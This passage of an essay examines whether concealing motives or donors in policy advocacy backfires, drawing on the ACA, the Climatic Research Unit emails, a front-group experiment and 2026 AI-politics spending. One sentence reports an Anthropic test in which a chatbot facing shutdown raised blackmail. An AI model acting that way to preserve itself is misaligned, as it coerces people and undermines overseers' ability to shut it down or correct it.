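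His account of the deception was also exaggerated. Congress had argued about the bill for most of a year, and its opponents had said loudly that the mandate was a tax. The subsidy from healthy people to sick ones wasn't much of a secret either, since the law openly stopped insurers from charging people more for being ill. The title of one commentary that rebuked him, Center for Public Integrity's *Obama administration let opponents define the Affordable Care Act*, suggests that obscurity also leaves a law's opponents to explain it.

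The law survived the outcry. The Kaiser Family Foundation's regular poll showed little change in opinion of it that autumn. Republicans had just won the Senate, but Obama could veto a repeal until he left office. In 2017 they held the White House and both houses of Congress, but their last attempt at repeal failed in the Senate by one vote. By then about 20 million people had gained health insurance, and some of them were contacting senators.

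Two of the measures Gruber described as disguised didn't last. Congress reduced the penalty for having no insurance to zero in 2017, and in 2019 it repealed the tax on expensive health plans before anyone had paid it. Unions and employers had always hated that tax, and the insurance mandate was unpopular long before anyone had heard of Gruber, so these changes don't show that taxes passed by stealth fail to survive. The rule that stops insurers from charging sick people more, which he also thought depended on obscurity, is still in force and very popular.

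Hot Air's *ObamaCare architect brags about lack of transparency in law* (2014) distinguishes these remarks from an earlier one that had caused legal trouble. In 2012 Gruber had seemed to say that people could get subsidies only in states that ran their own insurance exchanges. He later called this a "speak-o", but opponents cited it in a lawsuit that could have ended subsidies in most states. The Supreme Court rejected the lawsuit 6–3 in 2015. His remark about stupid voters was far more insulting, but it gave opponents no comparable legal argument, since courts don't normally strike down an insurance law because its supporters misled the public. In fact, the Court had upheld the mandate in 2012 because it could count as a tax, although Gruber said the bill would have failed if the mandate had been described that way.

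### The Climatic Research Unit emails

In November 2009, about three weeks before a United Nations climate summit in Copenhagen, somebody broke into a server at the University of East Anglia in England and published more than 1,000 emails. The emails came from the Climatic Research Unit, which compiles one of the main records of global temperature. Critics said they revealed a conspiracy to exaggerate global warming.

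In the most famous email, from 1999, the unit's director, Phil Jones, mentioned a "trick" to "hide the decline". The decline was in some tree-ring data. The density of the wood had followed temperature fairly well until about 1960 and then stopped doing so. For a graph on the cover of a report, Jones had left out the later tree-ring data and used thermometer readings instead. Many people thought he was hiding a fall in temperatures, but thermometers showed no such fall, and 1998 had been the hottest year on record.

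Several inquiries followed. A House of Commons committee reported in March 2010, a panel of scientists under Lord Oxburgh in April, and a longer review under Sir Muir Russell, a former civil servant, in July. None found that the scientists had invented or dishonestly manipulated their results. To check whether the unit could have controlled the temperature record by withholding data, Russell's team downloaded readings from public sources, wrote its own program in less than two days, and got similar results.

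But the inquiries also found faults. Russell called the 1999 graph misleading because it didn't explain how the director had joined the two kinds of data, though he accepted that joining them was reasonable if explained. Oxburgh's panel was surprised that researchers who relied so heavily on statistics hadn't worked more closely with statisticians. Russell and the Commons committee criticised the university for being unhelpful when critics asked for information. In 2008 the director had asked a colleague to delete emails about a report by the UN's climate panel. Britain's information regulator said that the university had mishandled requests, but the time limit for a prosecution had passed.

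The scientists were honest about their main claim but guarded about almost everything else. They thought their critics would misuse anything they released, and some probably would have. But refusing to release material made them look as if they were hiding something, and when the emails appeared, people who already suspected fraud took an ordinary shortcut as an admission of it.

Surveys differ on how much the leak damaged public trust. Anthony Leiserowitz and colleagues questioned about 1,000 Americans soon after it. The share who thought global warming was happening had fallen from 71 percent in late 2008 to 57 percent, and trust in scientists as a source of information about it from 83 to 74 percent. About half the people who had followed the story said it had made them trust climate scientists less. But most Americans hadn't heard about it, and the loss of trust was mainly among conservatives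 and people with strongly individualistic views. The researchers also considered other explanations, including the recession and a cold winter.

Jon Krosnick of Stanford found no overall fall in trust. In his June 2010 survey, 71 percent of Americans trusted environmental scientists at least moderately, about the same as in the previous two years. Only 9 percent both knew about the emails and thought they showed that climate scientists couldn't be trusted. But he asked different questions, and he asked them several months later, when trust may already have partly recovered. Belief in global warming had mostly recovered in the Yale surveys by 2012.

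The emails also do little to explain the disappointing result at Copenhagen. Saudi Arabia's negotiator used them to question the science, but the main dispute was over how much rich and developing countries should each do. The inquiries could not help at the summit because the first reported three months after it ended.

### What exposure does in an experiment

We can't rerun history without the leaks, but experimenters can show people a misleading campaign and then reveal who was behind it. *The Influence of Corporate Front-Group Stealth Campaigns* (Pfau, Haigh and colleagues, 2007) reports such an experiment with 204 students at three universities in the American Midwest.

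The experiment took four weeks and used three real organisations that the researchers classified as front groups. One of them, the National Wetlands Coalition, opposed federal limits on developing wetlands and had ExxonMobil among its sponsors. In the first week, the students gave their opinions about government action on wetlands, drug prices or litter. In the second, 116 of them read a general warning about groups that mislead the public, and the other 88 read an unrelated article about swearing. In the third, everyone read a press release from one of the groups, and in the fourth, everyone read a news story exposing the group and naming a sponsor.

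| Average score, from 1 to 7 | At the start | After the group's message | After exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for government action | 5.57 | 5.31 | 5.52 |
| Credibility of the front group | 4.78 | 5.15 | 4.18 |
| Credibility of the corporate sponsor | 5.15 | 5.26 | 4.63 |

The press release changed the students' support for government action only slightly, accounting for about 2 percent of the variation in scores (eta squared = 0.02). Exposure damaged reputations much more. When Pfau and colleagues compared credibility after exposure with credibility at the start, eta squared was 0.21 for both the groups and their sponsors. The sponsors' credibility fell by about half a standard deviation of the students' first ratings.

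The researchers' conclusion that exposure completely undid the persuasion holds only on average. Support among students who hadn't read the warning fell from 5.51 to 5.13, then recovered to 5.27, regaining about a third of the loss. Students who had read the warning ended slightly above where they began. A deceptive campaign may therefore keep some of its effect on people who weren't warned, even after they learn who paid for it.

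No group of students saw the press release but not the exposure, so some of the recovery might have happened anyway as the students forgot the message. The students were also judging corporations that wanted nearly the opposite of what their groups' names suggested. A parents' group run by an AI safety advocate would at least want the safety its name suggested, so people might forgive it more easily. But they might also have expected better of the advocate than of ExxonMobil.

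Later researchers have built mainly on the warnings, so the finding that exposure damages a sponsor's reputation still rests largely on Pfau's experiment. Boman (2023) cites a 2013 experiment by Claude Miller and colleagues in which advance warnings again helped people to resist stealth groups. Boman (2021) found that detailed warnings reduced the harm from disinformation aimed at an organisation. *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation* (Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker, 2017) reported that people who learned about misleading techniques in advance were less affected by false claims about climate science, but a 2021 attempt to replicate this failed. That experiment was about false experts, not front groups, so the failed replication is only indirect evidence against Pfau's result.

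The warning in Pfau's experiment didn't name any of the three groups. If one advocate's front group were exposed, an AI company's lobbyist could use the same method, warning legislators about safety groups that hide their real agenda and mentioning the one proven case. This might make legislators resist an honest parents' group too, although the experiment didn't test that.

### Whether the risk is worth taking

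In an invented example, a candid campaign has a 10 percent chance of getting its law passed. A misleading campaign has a 15 percent chance if nobody discovers the deception before the vote, but only a 2 percent chance if somebody does. If the chance of discovery is 30 percent, the misleading campaign succeeds 11.1 percent of the time:

0.7 × 15% + 0.3 × 2% = 11.1%

So an advocate who cared only about this law and had no objection to deceit would do better to mislead. Candour is the better choice if the chance of discovery is above 5/13, or about 38 percent.

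But most advocates run more than one campaign. If an advocate hides her aims in three independent campaigns, each with a 30 percent chance of discovery, the chance of at least one discovery is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 percent. Suppose legislators stop trusting her after the first discovery, so that each later campaign has only a 2 percent chance of success whatever she says. Her chances of success are then 11.1 percent in the first campaign, about 8.4 percent in the second and about 6.5 percent in the third. On average, the three campaigns would produce 0.26 laws, compared with 0.30 if she were candid throughout.

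Discoveries may not be independent. After one video of Gruber surfaced, people went looking for more. If one leaked email would reveal all three deceptions, the chance of at least one discovery is lower than the 66 percent for independent discoveries, but a single leak could ruin the whole campaign.

The deception can also hurt people who had no part in it. Suppose two honest safety groups are working on other bills, each with a 10 percent chance of passing. If the advocate's deception is exposed, legislators grow suspicious of everyone who worries about AI, and each bill's chance falls to 8 percent. With a 30 percent chance of exposure, the two groups lose an average of 1.2 percentage points between them (0.3 × 2 × 2), slightly more than the 1.1 points she gained by misleading. With five such groups, the loss would be 3 points. She has no right to put them at this risk without asking, and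 asking would mean telling them about the deception.

The result depends on the numbers assumed. If undetected deception raised the chance of success to 30 percent, deceiving people would be worth the risk in a single campaign as long as the chance of discovery was below about 71 percent. The real chance of discovery is especially hard to estimate because nobody can count the deceptions that were never discovered.

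A campaign has to tell its donors what they are paying for and its staff what they are working towards, so somebody usually writes the real aim down, which makes discovery more likely. The Discovery Institute's centre wrote its aim in a proposal that an office worker then had to photocopy. Gruber revealed his tactic himself when he explained it to fellow economists on camera, apparently because he thought it was clever. An advocate who relies on secrecy has to trust everyone who knows the secret, and has to trust herself not to boast about it.

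### Why some exposures cost more than others

| | Intelligent design in Dover | Affordable Care Act | Climatic Research Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the material came out | Five years before the board's vote | More than four years after the law passed | Three weeks before a summit |
| Did motive matter legally? | Yes, it could make the policy unconstitutional | Hardly at all | No, though the handling of information requests did |
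| Who would quickly miss the policy? | Almost nobody | Millions of people with new insurance | Few people, since no new treaty existed yet |
| What followed | The policy ended | The law survived | Trust fell, at least for a while, and the main findings stood |

The invented example assumes that discovery comes before the vote, when it can still change the result. If Gruber's video had appeared in early 2010, when Democrats barely had the votes to pass the bill, a few frightened members could have killed it. By November 2014, opponents needed new legislation to undo the law, and the president would have vetoed any such bill. The timing was worse for the scientists in England, whose emails appeared when governments were about to negotiate. The people who could clear the scientists needed months to do it.

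An early leak isn't always the worst kind, though. The wedge proposal leaked before it had led any school board to adopt intelligent design, so the centre had the next five years to explain itself and warn off clumsy allies. It tried to do both, but its critics used the same years to write a book and prepare expert testimony.

The legal relevance of motive made the most difference in Dover, but it usually wouldn't matter for an AI safety bill. A judge wouldn't strike down a requirement for yearly safety reports because its supporters privately feared extinction but talked about biological weapons instead. An AI company's lawyers might use the supporters' hidden aim to argue for a narrow reading of the law, and they would certainly mention it to legislators, but they would have to win mostly by political means.

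They might well win that way, because few voters would notice if the reports stopped. A woman with diabetes knows what she would lose if Congress repealed her health insurance, and she may phone her senator even if she has seen Gruber's video and dislikes him. Nobody has a comparable personal reason to defend a document that an AI company files with the state. Auditors would lose some business if Illinois stopped requiring companies to hire them, and an employee protected by a whistleblower law might speak up for it. Otherwise a reporting law depends on legislators who still believe in the reason an advocate gave them, and they may stop believing in it if they learn that the advocate had a different one.

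## Undisclosed aims and funders in AI politics

Since 2023, journalists and rivals have accused people on every side of AI politics of hiding something. A campaign can hide who pays for it, hide why it wants a law, or make false claims, and it can do any of these without the others. For example, an advocate might falsely tell a legislator that her bill will protect jobs, but the legislator would still know who was making the claim. A parents' group could send a letter that is accurate in every line but conceals both its donor and the donor's fear of human extinction. A brewery that ran an honest advertisement about children's teeth under its own name, in order to hurt a soft drink company, would be hiding only its motive.

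### Fellows in Washington

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money passed through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that recruits and trains the fellows. Open Philanthropy's main donor was Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic. Critics feared that the fellows would focus Congress on distant catastrophes instead of rules that would restrain AI companies now.

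Horizon's defenders replied that it takes no positions on policy and that each office decides what its fellow works on. Open Philanthropy had also published its grants to Horizon. Scientific societies have placed fellows in Congress since the 1970s. That December, Politico reported that Google, Microsoft and other technology companies were helping to pay for another group of congressional AI fellows.

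So Open Philanthropy hadn't hidden the money, although someone who met a fellow in a senator's office might not have known about it. It is harder to say whether the fellows had a hidden motive. Some probably feared extinction, but a fellow whose senator wants a bill on fake images may simply draft a good one. To support the critics' charge, a researcher would have to show that offices with these fellows pursued different AI policies from similar offices without them. Even then, the difference might exist because senators who already worried about catastrophe were more likely to ask for a fellow.

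The fellowships were part of a larger effort. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* describes how wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade urging elite institutions to take the risk of extinction seriously. People who entered the field this way found jobs in AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government.

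Politico's articles had few visible consequences, as OliviaJ noted at the time. In December 2023, the House Science Committee's leaders from both parties asked a federal agency to be more open about how it would choose outside groups for AI safety research grants. They had learned of the agency's plans separately, so the articles may not have prompted them. Politico also reported that the RAND Corporation, a think tank which received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year, had helped shape President Biden's executive order on AI. When Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, he objected to the burden on AI developers, not to RAND's donors.

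### An unsigned campaign

ControlAI's 2023 campaign against responsible scaling policies was open about the danger and about what it opposed, but neither its website nor its Twitter account named the people running it. A truck circled Parliament Square with "Responsible Scaling: No checks, No limits, No control" written on the back. ControlAI also posted an image of Dario Amodei with distorted colours, in the style of a political attack advertisement.

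In the comments on Leahy and Gabe's post about lying, Eric Neyman, a colleague of Paul Christiano's, asked whether they had any connection with ControlAI. He gave a 97 percent chance that at least one of them did, using a fairly broad definition of "connection". ControlAI's website soon named Andrea Miotti as the campaign's director and said he also worked at Conjecture, Leahy's company. The site had not included this information on 18 October.

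Neyman thought people who want to change policy should say who they are so that others can engage with them, especially if they attack individuals. He also thought readers needed to know about any connection to understand the post. Someone replied that his reasons would count against all anonymous political speech. People sometimes need protection from unfair retaliation, and you can answer an argument without knowing who made it. Neyman agreed that nobody should expose the organisers against their will.

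An employee who criticises her own company has a strong case for anonymity because she could lose her job. The case is weaker for an organisation that rents a truck to influence a government, since the people it criticises can't easily reply to a critic they can't identify. The anonymity was also awkward for Leahy, who was accusing others of misleading the public while someone at his own company directed an unsigned campaign.

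ControlAI's motive was plain, since anyone who saw its truck could tell that the group opposed responsible scaling policies. Its slogan was less fair, because these policies do contain checks and limits, although companies write them for themselves and can change them. Another commenter thought the quotations in the video were accurate, but worried that viewers would assume the people shown agreed with everything else on ControlAI's website.

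ControlAI later won the support of more than 100 British lawmakers with its briefings on extinction, so its early anonymity can't have done it much lasting harm in Parliament.

### The deepfakes campaign

Before it began those briefings, ControlAI campaigned against deepfakes (realistic AI-made images, video or audio of things that never happened). In 2026 Habryka, who helps run LessWrong, called the campaign misleading and complained of "extremely cherry-picked statistics". He doubted that ControlAI's staff thought deepfakes were "super bad", so he guessed that it had acted in bad faith. He suspected that they mostly wanted to slow AI down, which would make deepfakes a proxy issue, though he didn't use that term. He thought that restricting AI substantially because of deepfakes would do more harm than good if AI posed no risk of extinction.

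Gabriel Alfour, who had designed ControlAI's later campaign, said he didn't think this one had been misleading. He said the page was for the general public and was "not written in LessWrong English". A longer report set out the arguments. He asked how serious Habryka thought ControlAI believed deepfakes to be, and which parts of the page exaggerated the problem. He pointed out that Habryka had never sent him the case against regulating deepfakes, and invited him to write it.

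Alfour's history of ControlAI shows that deepfakes weren't its top priority. He says it started with short campaigns on a British AI summit, the EU's AI Act and deepfakes "to get things going funding-wise", then raised enough money to concentrate on superintelligence. But people often work on their second-greatest worry because somebody will pay for it. Habryka's charge holds only if the staff cared about deepfakes mainly as a way to slow AI down. Alfour also says the early campaigns discussed extinction among many other subjects, which would have made their larger aim easier to discover.

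A useful test is whether ControlAI's staff would have wanted the same law if they had been certain that AI could never escape human control. Only they can answer that, and a plain answer would have helped more than Alfour's questions did. Another critic in the same discussion was glad that ControlAI had moved on from campaigns about current issues, which the critic said often lead to scaremongering "in a kind of dishonest way". But ControlAI had changed its strategy well before this argument, so the accusation can't have caused the change.

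### How a donor's name disappears

By 2026 the larger disputes about concealment were about elections. A super PAC can spend without limit, but it has to report its donors to the Federal Election Commission. A "social welfare" nonprofit, or 501(c)(4), doesn't have to publicly disclose its donors, and it can give money to super PACs.

A super PAC's filings name its donors, but a donor who wants to help a candidate anonymously can give to a nonprofit that passes the money on to the super PAC. The filings then show only the nonprofit. People call this dark money. The Los Angeles Times reports that OpenSecrets, which tracks campaign spending, counted more than $1 billion of it in the 2024 elections.

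Two networks dominated AI spending in the 2026 elections:

| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| What it says it wants | Stronger safeguards | Light national rules that override state laws |
| Super PAC aimed at Democratic voters | Jobs and Democracy PAC | Think Big |
| Super PAC aimed at Republican voters | Defending Our Values PAC | American Mission |
| Nonprofit that needn't name its donors | Public First Action | Build American AI |
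| Direction of the money | Mostly from the nonprofit to the super PACs | From the main super PAC to the others and to the nonprofit |

Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million on condition that nobody used it to influence federal elections. According to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them*, the nonprofit had passed at least $5.5 million to its super PACs by April. That money must have come from other donors, whom Public First Action wouldn't name.

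Public First Action's transfers to the network's three super PACs had grown to $24.3 million by the end of October, according to *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, a Bellingcat investigation (Koltai, 2026). Anthropic's gifts to the nonprofit had meanwhile doubled to $40 million. If the same condition covered all of them, the whole $24.3 million came from donors whom the nonprofit doesn't have to name. The condition also restricts the nonprofit less than it seems to, because any of Anthropic's money spent on staff and opinion polls frees other donations for elections.

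Some supporters gave openly. By April the super PACs had reported gifts from six individuals, including Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic. Michael Cohen, an AI researcher at Berkeley, gave $500,000 and told Transformer that using a nonprofit in this way "seems pretty standard". Sledge reports that Amodei gave $1 million.

Cohen is right that the practice is common, but Public First Action lists "Accountability and Transparency" as its most important AI issue. Transformer concedes that secrecy about a dangerous AI system and secrecy about a donor are different problems. A donor may have a good reason to stay anonymous, such as an employer who would object. But voters can't tell whether an anonymous donor is a frightened researcher or an investor who hopes new rules will hurt a competitor. Opponents already accuse the AI safety community of promoting laws that favour Anthropic,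 and a list of donors would help people check that accusation.

Leading the Future is more open about its money. Its filings show $125 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders. Someone who sees a Think Big advertisement can use filings to trace the money through Leading the Future to these donors, while someone who sees one from Jobs and Democracy PAC can mostly trace it only as far as Public First Action.

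Leading the Future has hidden some things, though. Build American AI, the nonprofit it helps fund, almost certainly has other donors it doesn't name. Perplexity, an AI company that can't legally spend on elections because it is a government contractor, gave $100,000 through a separate company. Brockman says he gives as a private citizen, which lets OpenAI claim to be staying out of the elections.

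Public First also accuses Leading the Future of hiding its aim by publicly asking for a national standard while privately fighting any regulation. Common Dreams contrasts Leading the Future's stated support for rules on child safety and privacy with Build American AI's opposition to state laws. But these positions are compatible if the donors would accept a national law. Better evidence of a hidden aim would be a private document, or a record of the network fighting a strict federal bill that met its stated conditions.

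Donors' names can also come out too late to be useful. A super PAC doesn't have to report money it receives in the last weeks of a campaign until after the election. The group itself may also be unfamiliar to voters. The Intercept (2026) describes one with no record in Michigan politics that bought $5 million of advertisements in a Senate primary there, leaving voters to guess who was paying. Some suspected a pro-Israel lobbying group, which denied it. An AI company could fund advertisements through a similar group.

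### Advertisements that leave out AI

Koltai analysed more than 300 online video campaigns by AI-funded political networks and found that they often didn't mention AI, and that each network had paid for messages that contradicted each other. Leading the Future funded one advertisement praising Ben McAdams, a Democrat in Utah, because he "fought back against MAGA", Trump's movement, and another calling Chris Gober, a Republican in Texas, a "MAGA warrior". Also in Texas, Public First's super PACs supported the Republican Carlos De La Cruz and the Democrat Colin Allred with messages that took opposite attitudes to Trump.

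Each of these advertisements may be accurate, since McAdams may have opposed Trump's movement and Gober may support it. But the sponsors gave voters the candidates' views on Trump as the reason to choose them, and the contradiction shows that the sponsors didn't choose them for that reason.

The super PACs' names give little sign of their link to AI. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that candidates in Texas had received more than $2.8 million from AI-linked groups with names such as Defending Our Values PAC. *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) describes Leading the Future's first advertisement for Gober, which came close to the subject of AI by praising American investment in technology and the race to beat China. Other groups' advertisements had less to do with AI. The Los Angeles Times quotes one about a congresswoman who stood up to "big pharma".

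AI is unpopular, which gives Leading the Future an obvious reason to campaign on other issues. Ryan Cooper, a commentator quoted in Common Dreams, expected the group's advertisements to attack its opponents on unrelated matters for this reason. The tactic looks bad by Kant's test of publicity, because an advertisement that ended "OpenAI's president helped pay for this because he wants a national AI law" would probably win fewer votes.

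Public First's silence is more surprising, because large majorities want AI regulation. Its strategists presumably thought that voters in a Republican primary cared more about Trump's approval. The network spent more than $950,000 supporting Celeste Maloy, a congresswoman from Utah, and one advertisement used a quotation from Trump to praise her. The network told the Los Angeles Times that it liked her work on AI regulation, so it could have mentioned that in the advertisement too.

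When a campaign leaves AI out, the winner also hasn't promised voters anything about it. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, and he then backed state AI rules that its donors oppose. McAdams, one of its top beneficiaries, said after the election that he wanted "federal guardrails". Some of Public First's candidates could turn out to be just as independent.

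### Paying people to talk about AI

AI safety groups also pay for videos by people with their own audiences. ControlAI's own YouTube videos had drawn just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, but one video it paid another creator to collaborate on drew 1.6 million. An episode of Hank Green's science programme SciShow that it sponsored drew 1.8 million. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects and plans to spend $100,000 a month. The Frame Fellowship in Berkeley trained about a dozen creators for eight weeks and required 60 percent of the work they made in that time to be about AI's effects on society.

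YouTube requires creators to declare paid promotions, which it then labels for viewers. The Federal Trade Commission expects American creators to disclose payments clearly when they endorse a product, but its guidance suits products better than opinions about superintelligence. Federal election rules generally don't make creators disclose payments from political groups. Green's episode was openly sponsored. The Philadelphia Inquirer doesn't report how Frame's fellows labelled their videos. A fellowship is harder to label than a sponsored episode, because a fellow may choose her own topics and no single video is an advertisement. She could still tell her viewers about the fellowship and the 60 percent rule.

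Not all the creators share their sponsors' fears. Green said he leaned towards thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us", although he took the other views seriously. Janet Oganah, one of Frame's fellows, mostly discusses AI and work. If she believes what she says about jobs, she isn't misleading anyone, even if her recruiters hope her viewers will eventually worry about extinction. But viewers who don't know about the fellowship can't consider it as a reason she talks about AI so much.

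Sponsors who disclose their identity and motive can still exaggerate. One of the paid videos was titled "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You". Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, told the fellows about his video on an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot facing shutdown had raised the possibility of blackmail. Few people watched it until he changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", based on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper. It then drew 10 million views. The detail was real, but someone who saw only the title could easily have missed that the experiment was an artificial test.

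### The attacks on Alex Bores

Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, ran for Congress in Manhattan in 2026. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him in the Democratic primary and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Totals vary with what people count. Sledge gives $21.3 million for the two networks, and WYSU (2026), a public radio station, reports more than $23 million from groups linked to OpenAI and Anthropic.

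Both sides mentioned AI in their advertisements in this race. Public First said in its advertisement that Bores had seen how dangerous unregulated AI could be and had written the RAISE Act to hold big technology companies to account. Leading the Future attacked him for his support from technology billionaires. It pointed out that a super PAC belonging to Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire later convicted of fraud, had spent $100,000 to help elect Bores to the state legislature in 2022. In one advertisement, it asked whether such people should be "shaping AI safety for our kids".

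The advertisement's claim about Bankman-Fried was true, and anyone could find Leading the Future's donors in its filings. But the advertisement invited voters to distrust Bores for having the support of technology billionaires, who were also funding the effort to defeat him. Joe Lonsdale, a donor to the network, had stated a different objection more openly when he accused Bores of wanting to "harass and slow us down". Voters could have weighed that argument if the advertisement had made it.

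A separate super PAC, Dream NYC, spent more than $1.7 million supporting Bores. Its two largest donors worked on AI safety, one at Anthropic and the other at OpenAI. Transformer reports that a government accountability group thought the PAC's ties to his campaign raised concerns about illegal coordination.

Bores finished second to Micah Lasher in June. We can't tell how many votes he lost because of the attacks, because his supporters outspent his attackers and Lasher had advantages of his own, including having once worked for Jerry Nadler, the retiring congressman. Lasher also campaigned on AI safety, so although Bores, the author of a particular law, lost, Leading the Future did not get a winner who opposed AI regulation.

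### What the November elections showed

In November, voters elected 41 of the 48 candidates Leading the Future had backed, compared with 10 of Public First's 17. Sledge explains that this record means little because Leading the Future was spending mostly on safe seats, where its candidates were likely to win without its help. By late October, only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

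Crypto and AI super PACs supported the losing side in nine of the twelve competitive races that had a result by the following morning, according to White (2026) in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*. These groups had spent $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side. The figures combine the two industries, so they don't show the results of AI spending alone.

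In South Carolina, American Mission and a new super PAC called Building the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Senator Darline Graham, a Republican. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, made Graham's connection with the industry an election issue, calling her "Data Center Darline", and won. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler note in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that Trump had carried the state by 18 points in 2024. But Democrats also won in many places where AI super PACs had spent nothing, and several Republicans backed by Public First lost that night too.

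A swing towards Democrats can't explain why Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman in Los Angeles, lost to Angela Gonzales-Torres, a democratic socialist. Curi (2026), in *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates*, had reported in October that Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC with support from technology workers, would spend against Gomez and two Republicans because Leading the Future had backed them. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* reports that one of the Republicans, Aaron Flint of Montana, lost as well, and that Guardrails Alliance also spent $300,000 supporting Gonzales-Torres. Voters may have turned against Gomez when they learned who was funding him, though he was already vulnerable, having nearly lost to another left-wing challenger in 2022.

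In one exit poll, two-thirds of voters thought AI would do society more harm than good. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* cites another in which 56 percent called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their decisions. Neither figure measures whether these voters knew who had paid for the advertisements they saw.

Candidates who campaigned openly on AI could win. Manny Rutinel, who had promoted state AI laws in Colorado, made that record central to his campaign and won a seat in Congress. Scott Wiener, the author of SB 1047 and SB 53, won a congressional seat in California. Public First helped both candidates.

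### What exposure changed

Exposure had its clearest effect on donors. After the Bores primary, OpenAI employees protested strongly against Brockman's support for Leading the Future, and he withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million. The protest was part of the reason, according to Curi (2026) in *AI safety money floods into political races*. In October Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor the network had named, distanced himself from it and said he wouldn't give again. Sam Altman said the same month that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

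The network's spending also drew donations to its opponents. Cohen said the spending had motivated him in particular to give to Public First. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency investment fund, told Curi that he began donating because he didn't want politicians to stay silent about AI for fear of a rich enemy. By mid-October Guardrails Alliance had raised $11.7 million.

These events didn't require a leak, because Brockman's name was in public filings and Leading the Future had announced its budget to impress politicians. Employees and donors were reacting to what the network did openly as well as to anything it left out of its advertisements, so their reactions don't show how much people mind concealment.

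There is no good evidence that learning about a funder changed how people voted in 2026. It may have, because a 2015 experiment by Travis Ridout and colleagues found that attack advertisements from unfamiliar groups were less effective once people learned who funded the groups. A researcher could test this by showing the advertisement about the "MAGA warrior" to two groups of voters and telling only one that OpenAI's president had helped to pay for it. Repeating the test with an Anthropic-funded advertisement would show whether voters forgive concealment in a cause they favour.

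There is also no sign that these revelations changed any law. Senate Republicans have repeatedly blocked a bill that would make political nonprofits name their large donors, and the AI networks' spending hasn't revived it. The revelations did give the safety groups' opponents an argument. David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of the technology, and Trump's allies have attacked Anthropic and the effective altruists around it. But they already opposed most AI regulation, so learning about the safety groups' funding may not have changed their position.

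Public First Action's unnamed donors escaped the pressure that Brockman faced. Their employees and colleagues may have objected just as strongly to how the money was spent, but they didn't know whom to ask about it.
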